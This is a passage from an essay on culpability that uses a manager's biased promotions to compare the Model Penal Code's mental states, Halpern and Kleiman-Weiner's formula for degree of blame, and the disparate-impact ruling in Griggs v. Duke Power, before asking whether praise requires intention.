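Lawyers usually recognize states of mind between intending a result and being innocent of it. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states since 1962, distinguishes four kinds of culpability. A person acts *purposely* if he consciously aims to cause the result, and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.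 Unfair promotions are seldom crimes, but these categories are useful for thinking about the manager.

A manager may favour his old schools out of habit rather than on purpose. If he has never noticed the pattern, he is at most negligent, and only if a careful manager would have checked. If a colleague shows him the figures and he carries on as before, he is at least reckless, even though he may still have no wish to favour those schools. So a sociologist who points out a strategy that nobody intended may change what people are answerable for, even if they go on acting as they did.

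Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without mentioning intention at all. They ask how much more likely the bad outcome was, given what the person did, than it would have been if he had done something else. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost him more. If *d* is the difference in probability, *k* is the extra cost of the alternative and *N* is a number that determines how much costs matter, the degree of blame is

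*d* × (*N* − *k*) / *N*

Suppose the manager's usual method has a 60% chance of passing over the best candidate, while reading the applications without names or schools has a 20% chance. Then *d* is 0.4. If the second method costs 2 units more and *N* is 10, his degree of blame is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The numbers are invented, and choosing *N* requires a moral judgement that isn't part of the formula. But the formula separates what he could have prevented from what he was trying to do.

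The probabilities need not be the ones he believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. He thinks it is safe, but we should judge him by what he would have believed if he had read them. Likewise, a manager can't escape blame by never looking at his record.

American employment law can hold an employer liable even without fault of this kind. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had not been shown to relate to job performance. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the law covered the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Such a rule makes sense for organisations,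 where hundreds of decisions may produce a harmful pattern that no one person's state of mind explains.

Praise seems to work differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that a person deserves no praise for an outcome he didn't intend. By that standard the drilled Nim player deserves no credit for leaving safe combinations, though he may deserve some for winning. This seems too strict about skill, because people admire a fielder's perfectly timed run without supposing she intended to follow the tangent rule. They may be praising her ability and the years of practice behind it, which she probably did intend.
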